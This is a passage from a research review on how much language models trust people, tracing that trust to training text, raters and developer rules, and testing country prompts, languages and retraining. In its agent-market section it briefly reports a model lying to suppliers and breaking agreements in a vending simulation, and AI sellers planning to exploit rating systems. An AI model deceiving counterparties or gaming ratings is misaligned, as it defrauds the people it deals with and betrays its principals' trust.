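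Reports of fraud are probably more likely to make a model distrustful than reports of earthquakes. Kumar and colleagues made a copy of Qwen suspicious by training it on documents about exploitative users. They trained two other copies on emotional accounts of good and bad luck that was nobody's fault. When these two copies described individual users, only 4% of items portrayed the user as manipulative, compared with 36% for the suspicious copy. Training a copy on text about misbehaving AI systems also had little effect on its beliefs about users, and it endorsed a bleak account of them only 7.8% of the time.

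The documents changed beliefs much more predictably than behaviour. The model sent an unfamiliar person similar amounts on average whether accounts of exploitative users made up 1% of the training text ($4.38) or all of it ($3.51). Kumar and colleagues started from a finished assistant, so their results show that text can alter a model's expectations of people, but they don't show how much of an ordinary assistant's trust comes from pretraining.

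Kazemi and colleagues provide broader but weaker evidence. They compared how well models reproduce a country's survey answers with how much online text exists in a language spoken there. The logarithm of the number of websites in a language accounted for 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's error rates and 72% of the variation in GPT-4-turbo's. Errors were more than five times as common for the languages with the least text as for those with the most.

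This correlation is weak evidence about a model's default level of trust. The prompts named a country, so the study measured how accurately the models described each society, and a model can describe Danes accurately without defaulting to their level of trust in strangers. The study also didn't control for income, and rich countries tend to have more websites. On questions about trust, the amount of text made little difference.

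*Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo and Churina, 2026) claims more directly that models pick up cues about trustworthiness in pretraining and that later training only refines them. It found that the internal activity of three small models differed between texts that people would find trustworthy and texts they wouldn't. But all three models had already been through post-training, and the ability to recognize a trustworthy text doesn't determine how trusting a model is.

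### What post-training changes

Tao and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models they tested leaned towards self-expression values, the end of the cultural map associated with trust, but differed considerably on the secular axis. GPT-3.5-turbo was much more secular than GPT-3. Unlike GPT-3, it was trained with human feedback, and Tao and colleagues suggest that the raters' own culture may have caused the shift. They acknowledge that this is partly speculation, since OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its later models. If the raters did cause the shift, the lean towards self-expression has some other cause, such as the training text or the English prompts, because GPT-3 already had it.

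OpenAI's report on GPT-4 also stated that most of its "alignment data" was in English and that it had designed and tested its safeguards mostly from a US-centric point of view. That doesn't show where the raters lived, because companies can hire English speakers almost anywhere. A search in December 2026 found no figures on where the raters of current commercial models live.

Such figures wouldn't settle where a model's level of trust comes from, because raters judge replies and may pass on their idea of good manners rather than their own level of trust. A rater in Bogotá who would never lend money to a stranger may still prefer an assistant that speaks kindly of people.

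Training can also exaggerate whatever preference the raters have. In a common form of post-training, the developer rewards some replies over others and penalizes the model for moving too far from where it started. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the theoretical result:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

A larger β means that training gives more weight to reward. Suppose a model initially gives the trusting answer 30% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer that answer to the careful one. The usual way of turning preferences into rewards gives the trusting answer a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so training multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.5 to the power β. Its probability rises to 39% if β is 1, 76% if β is 5 and 96% if β is 10. With β at 10, the model is far more trusting than either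 the text it learned from or the people who rated it. It would match the raters only if β were about 3.

Dierking and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas, always favouring the same side of a cultural difference such as individualism against collectivism. Models that learned from example answers soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions, even if they had leaned the other way before. This included questions about work and family, which the training had left out. Trust was not one of the differences tested, and real post-training is rarely so one-sided. But if raters consistently rewarded charitable remarks about people, the same process could probably override a wary view learned from text.

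*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) examines the effect of ordinary post-training by comparing Llama 3.1 70B with three successive versions of Tulu 3, an assistant made by post-training it. Each model received descriptions of World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries and predicted their answers. In the table, a ratio of 1 means that the model's answers varied as much as the respondents' did.

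| Stage of training | Spread of answers relative to people's | Exact answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 1.22 | 50.3 |
| After learning from example replies | 0.59 | 51.2 |
| After learning from preferences between replies | 0.64 | 49.7 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.60 | 50.6 |

Training on example replies halved the spread of the model's answers and barely improved accuracy. The original model, before this training, came closer to the distribution of human answers than any other model in the study. Part of the change may come from the format, because the original model had to complete a text while the others answered in a chat. Still, the result suggests that an assistant that nearly always gives the same answer about trust may have learned to do so in post-training rather than from a society in which people agree.

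*Value Drifts* (2025) also found that example replies have a larger effect than preferences. Training on example replies set a model's values on subjects such as abortion, and later training on two popular preference datasets hardly changed those values. Dierking and colleagues produced large shifts with preferences, but their preferences always favoured one side, which those in the popular datasets presumably don't. The people who write example replies may therefore influence a model's trust more than the people who rate replies. Researchers trying to identify whose views a model's answers reflect should ask about both groups.

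*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports David Rozado's finding that chat models lean left on political tests, while the models they started from are comparatively neutral. That neutrality is hard to interpret, because a model that answered almost at random would look neutral too. Post-training also doesn't move every model in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models before and after post-training on conflicts between personal preferences and social norms. Llama moved most strongly towards personal preferences and Qwen moved slightly that way, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards following the norms. If trust behaves similarly, each developer's post-training could raise or lower it.

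Raters might even change a model's view of people without reading anything about trust. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open models on a few hundred short reactions to events such as a late bus. Each set of reactions expressed one belief about the self, such as being incapable or being lovable. The models then chose answers expressing that belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often on parts of a questionnaire that the training hadn't covered, and they also attributed it to other people. Training on emotionally neutral replies made three of the models 14 to 24 points more likely to choose answers expressing a sense of worth. So training a model to sound calm and capable could plausibly also affect how it regards strangers, although the questionnaire didn't measure that.

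None of these before-and-after comparisons used the standard trust question. Running that test would be easy, because Llama 3.1 70B and the Tulu models are available to download. A researcher could measure the probability that each version assigns to "most people can be trusted", presenting the two answers in both orders. The result would show whether post-training raised the level of trust, but not whose judgement was responsible for the increase.

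### Rules about whom to trust

Developers also write down how their models should treat people. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, included the default "Assume best intentions from the user or developer", according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. A later version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), tells models to follow a "clearly defined chain of command", which determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict (OpenAI, *Our approach to the Model Spec*). Material from other sources has even less authority, a rule that *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarizes as "Untrusted Data is ignored by default".

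Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution of about 20,000 words for its Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* says the document covers how Claude should balance helpfulness to its "principals", which are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the end users. In a podcast, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how Anthropic uses the constitution in training, both when the model learns from examples and when it learns from rewards. Written rules therefore take effect through post-training. Unlike with raters' preferences, a company chooses the standard in advance.

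Much of this concerns obedience, which is different from generalized trust. A bank clerk follows the manager's instructions and ignores orders shouted from the queue, however much the clerk trusts people in general. Similarly, a model that ignores a command hidden in a web page can still rely on the facts on that page. The instruction to assume the best intentions comes much closer to generalized trust, though it covers only users and developers, not everyone a user might meet.

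A developer that writes a rule like that is choosing how much its model trusts people. OpenAI could adopt the rule without believing that most people are honest, because an assistant that suspected everybody would be of little use. Suspicion also doesn't reliably make a model safer. Kumar and colleagues' suspicious copy of Qwen helped less than the original with harmless requests but more with malicious ones. If a model with such a rule answers that most people can be trusted, its answer may match the Danes' because of the rule rather than anything it learned from them.

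What developers decide and what a model inherits are not fully separate, because the people who write the rules are shaped by the societies they grew up in. Tao and colleagues list the values of OpenAI's American developers among the possible causes of its models' Western lean. An American might consider it common sense to presume good faith, where someone from a less trusting society would see a choice.

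Rules don't fully determine behaviour. OpenAI says in the 2025 version of the document that its production models don't yet completely reflect it. Its models also vary widely in trust games. In early 2025 Li and colleagues reported a "collapse" of trust in its then-newer models, and GPT-5 Nano scored far below OpenAI's other models on Affonso's trust index. A company's rules evidently don't give all its models the same level of trust, at least towards imaginary partners in a game. The rules may have more effect on how models treat actual users.

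### What Qwen, DeepSeek and AceGPT imply

Models do not simply take on the values of the country that built them. Nguyen and Ahmad placed four Chinese models on the cultural map, and all four leaned further towards self-expression than two of the American models. The three Qwen2.5 models scored between 1.81 and 3.38 on that axis and Yi-6B scored 3.28, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.28 and Gemma2-2B scored 0.88.

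Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, found the same mismatch with a different survey. They gave eight models the questions behind Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of culture, such as individualism and attitudes to authority, and added up each model's distance from each of six countries across the dimensions. DeepSeek-V3.1 was 52 points from the United States, closer than any of the American models. GPT-5 was 87 points away and Claude Opus 4 was 114. Both DeepSeek models were farther from China than from any other country tested. Two American models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, were closest to Iran.

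A developer's nationality is a poor guide to a model's answers. Luther and Brown conclude that the answers reflect biases in the training data, but they didn't examine or change any training data. Post-training could have produced the same pattern.

The results don't rule out training text as the cause, though. A Chinese company that trains on the web will also collect a lot of English, so Qwen and GPT may have learned from many of the same pages. Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, so the Chinese models may have drawn on what they learned from English text. The Chinese text available to developers is also a distorted record of Chinese opinion. Kazemi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, who trained language software separately on two Chinese encyclopedias. The software trained on Baidu Baike, which is censored, associated democracy with more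 negative words than the software trained on Chinese Wikipedia.

AceGPT-7B looked like a better test because its developers had trained it further on Arabic text. But it refused the question on national pride in all 30 wordings, so Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place it on the map. When they used the midpoint of the scale as the missing answer, only as an illustration, the model's nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby. They take this as evidence against the idea that training text determines cultural position, and suspect that the Western lean comes more from how researchers have given models the survey. This evidence is weak because it rests on one invented answer, and because extra Arabic training doesn't erase what a model learned earlier. AceGPT usually answered the trust question, so a researcher could compare its answers with those from Arab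 countries without using the map.

The test can't be the whole explanation either, because all twelve models answered the same English questions, and some mostly chose trust while others mostly chose care. That difference must come from the models themselves.

Tracing a model's level of trust to China is also hard because China and Sweden score the same on the standard trust question. A model that had learned Chinese answers would respond to it the same way as one that had learned Swedish answers. Questions about trusting people one meets for the first time would distinguish the two countries better.

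### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could separate the causes by training small models from scratch and changing one thing at a time. For example, they could train one group of models on text by Danish writers and another on the same amount of text by Brazilian writers on similar subjects, since Denmark and Brazil are near opposite ends of the survey rankings for trust. Translating all the text into English would keep language out of the comparison, though some nuance would be lost.

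Some models in each group would then be post-trained on Danish raters' judgments, and the rest on Brazilian raters' judgments of the same pairs of replies. Half of the resulting assistants would also learn a written rule to presume good intentions. Two kinds of text, two groups of raters, and the presence or absence of the rule make eight kinds of assistant. The researchers would need to train several of each, because chance alone makes training runs differ.

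Suppose that, without the rule, the assistants gave the trusting answer this often:

| | Danish raters (%) | Brazilian raters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Danish text | 70 | 66 |
| Brazilian text | 50 | 46 |

Changing the text moves the level of trust by 20 points and changing the raters moves it by 4, so the text would be the main cause. If the level followed the raters' country instead, the raters would be the main cause. If the rule brought all the assistants to about 90%, a developer's decision could override both the text and the raters. Testing the models before post-training as well would show whether the two kinds of text had already produced different levels of trust.

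The researchers would have to repeat every measurement with the order of the answers reversed and the question reworded. A gap that disappeared when "most people can be trusted" came second would be an effect of the answer order. They should also ask separately about trust in family, neighbours and new acquaintances, and have the models predict how many strangers would return a lost wallet, since a model could learn Danish manners without learning to expect people to be as honest as they are in Denmark.

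Even if text clearly affected a model's level of trust, we wouldn't know which features of the text were responsible, because Danish and Brazilian writing differ in many ways. Matched documents like those of Kumar and colleagues, which differ only in people's motives, could help narrow that down. Researchers could write similar documents about strangers who keep or break their word, and mix them into pretraining from the beginning instead of adding them to a finished assistant.

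## Whether naming a country, changing the language or retraining shifts the level

Users and developers can try to change whose views a language model expresses. The easiest method is country prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a person from a named country. A user can also write in that country's language, and a developer can retrain a finished model on survey answers from that country. Researchers have tested all three methods on values in general but have rarely reported separate results for trust.

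### Naming a country

For each of 107 countries and territories, Tao and colleagues repeated their ten survey questions with prompts that told the model it was an average human being born and living there. GPT-4o's average distance from the country on the cultural map fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the model moved closer to 71% of the countries. GPT-3.5-turbo's average distance fell less, from 3.35 to 2.83.

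Naming a country worked much worse for some countries than it did on average. Naming Jordan moved GPT-4o from 4.10 units away from that country to 0.36, but naming Switzerland moved it from 0.45 units away to 2.48. Naming Finland moved it from 0.20 units away to 2.43, so the instruction to be Finnish shifted GPT-4o's position by at least 2.2 units.

Newer models have done better at a slightly different task. Daryani and colleagues asked four 2026 models to estimate how a country's people would answer, rather than to answer as one of them. Naming the country reduced the average distance from 0.49–0.62 to 0.15–0.24. This was a reduction of 61% to 71%, depending on the model, compared with 35% for GPT-4o. The two studies scale the map differently, but these percentages are comparable. The models were most accurate about Iran and least accurate about Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were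 also among the five worst.

The models' estimates for a country also tended to be out of date. On average, they most resembled a survey taken 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one, and adding the year to the prompt barely helped. If this is also true of trust, a model would underestimate trust in a country where it has risen quickly, such as Britain.

Luther and Brown had eight models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from six countries. Naming the country in the prompt reduced the total distance from the six countries for seven of the models but increased it by 27% for Llama 3.1. In the strangest case, every model told to be French gave answers closer to those of the United States than to those of France. DeepSeek-V3.1 was 209 points from France and 60 from the United States. The models may have been answering as a generic Westerner.

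Neither Hofstede's dimensions nor a position on the cultural map shows a level of trust. A model that treated the French as Americans would probably overestimate their trust, since 26% of French people say that most people can be trusted, compared with 37% of Americans, but nobody appears to have tested this. The best evidence on trust itself comes from the four 2026 models, whose estimates, averaged over all the populations, were within about two percentage points of the survey. The estimates for individual countries could still be far off.

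### How accurate knowledge can produce a caricature

A model told to be Finnish may play a stereotype of a Finn, but it could exaggerate even if it knew exactly what Finns think. With Tao and colleagues' forced choice at a temperature of 0, a model that accurately played an average citizen would always give the country's most common answer. On the standard trust question, the results would look like this:

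| Country | People who say most people can be trusted (%) | Trusting answers from a perfectly informed model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 63 | 100 |
| United States | 37 | 0 |
| Colombia | 5 | 0 |

When a character always gives its country's most common answer, the real gap of 26 points between Sweden and the United States becomes 100, and the gap of 32 points between the United States and Colombia disappears. Other questions show the same distortion. Suppose 65% of a country's people give the liberal answer to each of five questions, compared with 40% of people worldwide. The country is 25 points above the world average, but the character is 60 points above it. The distortion is smallest where nearly everyone agrees, which may be part of the reason Jordan worked so much better than Finland.

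This can't be the whole explanation, because Luther and Brown used the highest temperature setting and collected 50 sets of answers for each country. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 varied their answers most between countries, and Luther and Brown think they varied them too much. By contrast, Daryani and colleagues found no model that significantly exaggerated the differences between countries, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.6-Plus made countries look somewhat too similar. Asking a model for percentages therefore seems safer than asking it to play a character, although the studies also used different models.

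### Simulated populations in the trust game

Some researchers give the model much more information than a nationality by building characters from survey respondents. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) turned World Values Survey records into descriptions that begin "You are" and give details such as country, age, education, income and religion. The characters then played the standard trust game.

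Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, both since replaced, played the senders. With both models, characters sent more if they were better educated or placed themselves in a higher social class. The effect of education fits the survey results from France. With Gemini, characters aged 16 to 34 also sent more than those aged 55 and over, the reverse of the age pattern in British surveys.

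The two models sent different amounts overall, even though both played people from the same survey. Those people have only one average level of trust, so at least one model's level must be wrong. Guan and colleagues conclude that the differences between social groups are more reliable than the level. The models' agreement on those differences is limited support for this conclusion, because both may have learned the same assumptions about class and education.

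They also report that the age gap became clearer as they added characters. Larger samples reduce chance variation. If transfers have a standard deviation of $2, the standard error of the average is 20 cents with 100 characters and 0.2 cents with a million. But if the model wrongly portrays young people as trusting, adding characters will make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

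The survey's respondents had also answered the standard trust question, so the researchers could have run a better check by testing whether characters based on trusting people sent more than characters based on wary ones. They could also have compared each country's characters with human players there, but they report neither comparison.

### Changing the language

Prompting in a country's language might help if a model draws on different text in different languages. Liu and colleagues tested this with eight languages and ten countries, again asking models for percentages. Using the local language brought the percentages closer to the country's own in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. The table shows scores for two countries over 144 questions, where 1 is a perfect match.

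| Prompt | China, average of eight models | China, GPT-5 | Germany, average of eight models | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| Local language, no country named | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| English, country named | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Local language, country named | 0.859 | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.913 |

On average, switching languages helped about as much as naming the country, and doing both helped more. But for GPT-5, the newest model tested, naming the country helped much more than switching languages, and once the prompt named the country, the language made almost no difference. Prompting it in German without naming the country slightly lowered its score.

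Earlier results were less favourable. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2023 study of a Claude model found no improvement from translating questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. That study measured the model's answer probabilities instead of asking it for percentages, which may explain the different result. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that older models expressed fairly consistent values within one language but could answer the same question differently in Chinese and English. Changing the language can therefore change a model's answers without bringing them closer to those of the people who speak it.

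Language is also an imprecise way to specify a level of trust. Portuguese is spoken in both Portugal, where 17% of people say that most people can be trusted, and Brazil, where 7% do. Among English-speaking countries, the share ranges at least from 13% in Nigeria to 43% in the United Kingdom.

No published study seems to have asked the standard trust question, or run the trust game, in several languages while keeping everything else the same. Kazemi and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 21 languages, but their prompts also named a country, so the effect of the language isn't separable. Studies of other games do show that language affects how models treat their partners:

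- **Shared contributions:** In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three older models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to start out more cooperative in English than in Vietnamese, where cooperation often fell faster and further.
- **Bargaining:** *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) covers 4,320 games in English and several Indian languages. Models traded more with each other in every Indian language than in English, and negotiations over a sale took longer in Punjabi.

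These results don't follow national levels of trust in any obvious way. Indians are less likely than Americans or Britons to say that most people can be trusted, yet the models traded more in Indian languages. Translation can also change a game's instructions. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that cooperation varied with the language, but it doesn't attribute the differences to language or culture because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the objective differently from the others.

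Guan and colleagues provide some evidence on trust in what other people say. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash simulate conversations in Chinese and French and counted how often the listener's opinion changed. On whether short videos reduce attention spans, it changed in 30% of the Chinese conversations and 25% of the French ones. On whether the Earth is flat, the figures were 45% and 47%. Neither language made the characters more persuadable on every topic, so this experiment gives no reason to think that the language used sets a general level of trust.

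Asking a model to imitate a native speaker is not the same as asking it in that speaker's language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions about problems with friends, partners, relatives and colleagues. The models read and answered the questions in one of 12 languages, such as Korean or Swedish, in one version, and answered in English as a native speaker of that language in the other. They also had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation.

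The models chose confrontation 34.1% of the time when they answered in English, 32.3% when they played a native speaker and 28.8% when they answered in that speaker's language. Playing the speaker produced only about a third of the shift that the language did. The difference persisted when Won and Hu kept only the questions that translated best. They had no answers from real speakers, so nobody knows which version matches them better. Readiness to confront a friend isn't a measure of trust either, but researchers who want to know how a model treats strangers in Korean evidently have to test it in Korean.

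### Retraining on survey answers

Retraining changes the model itself, so users don't have to word their prompts in a particular way. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, retrained six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 20 respondents in each of 14 countries. They then gave the models descriptions of other respondents and compared the predicted answers with the real ones. Every model became more accurate, by about 2 to 12 points on a 100-point scale.

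The one trust result they describe in detail is much less encouraging. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of the human respondents said "somewhat". Retraining on people's own answers led nearly all the models to answer "not very much" for every respondent, a lower level of trust than most people had reported.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models defaulted to a cautious option close to most human answers, but more than half of the respondents chose "somewhat", so always giving that answer would have scored higher on the study's own measure. The training sample may be responsible, since the researchers deliberately selected respondents with varied answers. The human percentages also match 14, 7 and 4 people out of 26, which suggests the comparison group for this question was very small. The result is therefore better evidence that retraining can make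 a model's answers unanimous than that it generally makes models distrustful.

Retraining a model to represent one population can also distort how it represents others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes an experiment with Bielik-11B, a Polish model that had represented some groups of Americans inaccurately. The researchers retrained it on those groups' answers to non-religious questions, then tested it on how important God is in people's lives. Its error fell by 17% for the targeted Americans but rose by 50% for Chinese groups. The retrained model rated God as more important for almost everybody, which brought its answers closer to those of religious Americans and, to some extent, Slovaks, but further from those of the much more secular Chinese.

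The same kind of retraining failed with Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model. Retraining it on Chinese answers increased its error for the targeted Chinese groups by 14%. Neither result concerns trust. But if retraining affects answers about trust as it did answers about religion, a model retrained on Danish answers could start to portray Brazilians as trusting too.

### The same average with a different spread

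The Bielik experiment used each group's most common answer as the training example, so the examples contained no disagreement within a group. Even training that gets the average right can lose the spread. Suppose a survey asks people how far they trust someone they have just met, with answers from 1 ("completely") to 4 ("not at all"):

| | Completely (%) | Somewhat (%) | Not very much (%) | Not at all (%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
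|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.81 |
| Model A | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 2.5 | 1.50 |

Both models match the national mean exactly, but Model A produces no characters who trust strangers completely, and Model B produces five times too many. A bank that tested a fraud warning on Model A's characters would miss the customers who probably need it most.

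Without retraining, Google's Gemma3-12B answered the question about God with 7 out of 10 for nearly every group. Its average was close to the American mean of 6.7, but it missed the spread of answers, since 39% of Americans answer 10 and many answer 1. Matching the American groups' answers would require moving each of the model's answers by 2.6 points on average.

Zhang and colleagues found that retraining made this problem worse. Human respondents gave an average of 3.61 different answers per question, while the models gave between 2.06 and 2.66 before retraining and between 1.06 and 1.71 afterwards. The study's main measure of diversity compares people from different countries, so it doesn't directly measure disagreement within a country. But a model that gives almost everyone in 14 countries the same answer must also have lost most of the disagreement within each one.

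The models became both more accurate and more uniform because a common answer is a good guess for any individual. If 63% of Swedes trust most people, predicting that every Swede does will be right 63% of the time. A model that instead gave the trusting answer to a random 63% of Swedes would reproduce the country's split but be right about individuals only 53% of the time. A developer who selects models by their accuracy on individuals will therefore tend to select ones that leave out minority answers.

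### Reporting a society's trust and acting on it

The best recent models can estimate how people answer the trust question, at least on average, but there is no good evidence that they show the same level of trust in their behavior when they play those people. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites a benchmark by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which models that could accurately describe a group's opinions often failed to reproduce them when answering as its members. Tao and colleagues also warn that a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in ordinary use.

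For now, a model's correct figure for Danish trust is no reason to expect the Danish characters it plays to act like Danes. Results from trust games support this caution. Guan and colleagues' two models gave different estimates of how much the same population would send, and Kumar and colleagues' retrained copies of OLMo sent strangers little even though they predicted a profit.

A direct test would have one model estimate, for both Denmark and Brazil, what share of people say that most people can be trusted and how much people send in a trust game. The model would also play several hundred residents of each country, one at a time, and choose how much each sends. Researchers would run the same game with people in both countries. Survey figures couldn't replace those games, because people's answers often don't match how much they send. If the model's estimates matched the amounts people sent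 but the amounts from its role-played residents didn't, the error would come from the role-play and not from the model's information about the two countries.

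## What level of trust a model should have

Developers and users can change how trusting a model is, at least roughly, so they have to decide what level to aim for. The right level depends a lot on the task, because a mistake has different consequences when a model advises someone about a stranger, spends a user's money or writes a message in the user's name.

### What misplaced trust and distrust cost

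Suppose a user in Bogotá finds a room online, advertised by a stranger who wants a $200 deposit to hold it. If the offer is genuine, the room is worth $100 more to the user than the next best one. If it is a fraud, the user loses the $200. Viewing the room first would cost $10 in time and bus fares and would expose any fraud. The table shows the user's average gain or loss.

| Chance that the offer is genuine (%) | Pay now ($) | View first ($) | Refuse ($) |
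|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −185 | −5 | 0 |
| 50 | −50 | 40 | 0 |
| 90 | 70 | 80 | 0 |
| 99 | 97 | 89 | 0 |

The user could lose $200 if the model is too trusting, or miss a better room if it is not trusting enough. But viewing the room first is the best choice whenever the chance that the offer is genuine is between 10% and 95%, so two models with very different levels of trust in strangers could give the same good advice. Only 5% of Colombians say that most people can be trusted. A model that wrongly used this figure as the chance that the offer is genuine would tell the user to refuse.

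Suppose a user in a small Danish town is at the shared front door when a stranger claims to be staying with the neighbour upstairs. If the user lets in a thief, the neighbours bear much of the loss, although they had no say in the decision. If the user turns away a real guest, the guest waits in the rain and the neighbour may be offended. A phone call upstairs would settle it, but where people usually take strangers at their word, even checking may seem rude. Local custom can therefore affect how rude a check seems, even if it reveals little about this visitor.

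People also notice misplaced trust more than misplaced suspicion. A user who pays a fraudster soon finds out, but one who turns down an honest landlord probably never learns that the landlord was honest. Developers who learn about bad advice mainly from complaints will therefore hear too little about models being too suspicious.

### When an agent has to believe a seller

An AI agent that buys things for its user can make either mistake many times before anyone notices. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play the buyers and sellers of an expert service, such as medical treatment or legal advice. Each buyer had a big or a small problem, and only the seller could tell which. The cheap treatment solved only small problems, so a seller could cheat by giving the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. Buyers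 earned 10 minus the price if the seller solved their problem, lost the price if not, and earned 1.6 if they stayed out of the market.

In markets that lasted one round and had no rules against cheating, buyers avoided nearly all sellers. This made sense when sellers had no instructions about their aims, because those sellers always planned to cheat. At their average high price of 8, a buyer would have lost 3 on average. But buyers also avoided sellers whom the researchers had told to care only about fairness. Those sellers charged about 4 or 8, depending on the treatment, and were mostly honest, so a buyer could have expected to earn about 4. By avoiding them, these buyers lost more than half of what they could have earned.

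Over 16 rounds, the buyers made the opposite mistake. Prices fell, and by the fourth round almost everyone was buying, although self-interested sellers kept trying to cheat. When buyers could recognize these sellers from earlier rounds, a group of four buyers earned $55 in total, about half the $102 they would have earned by staying out. Erlei and Meub found that buyers paid attention to prices and largely ignored the sellers' incentives. Making GPT-5.1 more or less trusting in general would have corrected one mistake and worsened the other. A rule requiring sellers to solve the buyer's problem worked better. Every buyer took part, though many sellers still overcharged. In Yamagishi's terms, the rule provided assurance, so buyers needed less trust.

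Models also differ in how easily dishonest sellers mislead them. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents ordered from simulated restaurants and contractors, some of which made false claims. These claims almost never misled Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they often led GPT-4o and two small open models to pay the dishonest businesses. But all the models, including Sonnet, strongly favoured the first offer they received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time.

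Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a year and some suppliers try to exploit it. According to Futurism, Andon Labs blamed GPT-5.1's weak performance mostly on "having too much trust in its environment and its suppliers". In one case, the model paid a supplier before receiving a specification of the order.

An agent may also have to deal with other companies' agents, and evidence about how honest people are won't help much there. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in a simulated competition after breaking 11 agreements. Some were price-fixing agreements, which customers would want broken, but Opus also lied to suppliers. Good ratings may not be much protection either. In *Strategic Exploitation in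 LLM Agent Markets* (2026), AI sellers often intended to exploit weaknesses in a market's rating system without being told to. The rate was 63% for one weakness and 16% for another. These figures measure intentions, not successful frauds, but a buying agent should probably give ratings less weight where AI sellers are common.

### When a model writes in its user's name

If a model makes users' messages sound more trusting than the users intend, as Tao and colleagues warn, the messages could misrepresent the users or suggest that they don't fit into their own organization. In a market where buyers are usually wary, a warm message could also make the sender look like an easy target. But Tao and colleagues didn't test any messages.

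Experiments show that writing assistance can make people from different countries write more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 Indians and Americans write short texts in English, some with suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions raised the average similarity between Indian and American texts from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means the same. They moved Indian writing towards the Americans' unassisted style more than they moved American writing towards the Indians'. The effect was clearest in emails asking a boss for leave. A program that guessed the writer's country was right 83% of the time for texts written without AI and 60% for texts written with it.

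A model can also pull Americans away from their usual style. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 175 Japanese and American workers wrote to a boss in their own language. Each wrote one email alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with a deferential AI draft. The researchers counted apologies, polite requests and similar expressions per 100 words.

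| Writers | Change with direct draft | Change with deferential draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

The drafts that clashed with a group's usual style changed its emails 10 to 16 times as much as the other drafts did. This is largely to be expected if people barely edit a draft, because the final email then keeps the draft's style, however different the writer's own would have been. On average, more than 85% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. The researchers also chose drafts that differed as much as possible. The clash may be smaller in ordinary use, since the three models that produced the drafts were more deferential when prompted in Japanese.

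Neither experiment confirms the warning about trust, because apologizing to a boss is not the same as trusting strangers. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, measured strangers' trust in AI users rather than AI users' trust in strangers. In a trust game, 802 British readers chose how much of a 20p stake to send to people who had each authored a short political text. Readers sent 1.56p more if an AI model had written the text for the author. The difference was 2.49p where the model had most changed how the author came across, and 0.58p where it had changed this least.

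The models, all from 2025, made authors seem friendlier and more confident. Nothing suggests that they made authors more honest, so readers had no good reason for the extra trust. Authors edited only 23% of the AI texts, and warning them about such distortions didn't make them edit more.

### Matching the user's society

Matching the user's society makes the most sense when a model writes on the user's behalf, because a cautious person should be able to send a cautious message. Tao and colleagues point out that many people have to use English at work but would rather express their own culture's values than American ones. Sakai and colleagues also want writing assistants to adapt to their users' styles.

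However, nationality is a poor guide to what a user wants. Trust differs greatly within countries, and telling GPT-4o to answer as a Finn moved its answers away from Finland's position on the cultural map. A model could learn more from a few of the user's emails than from their nationality.

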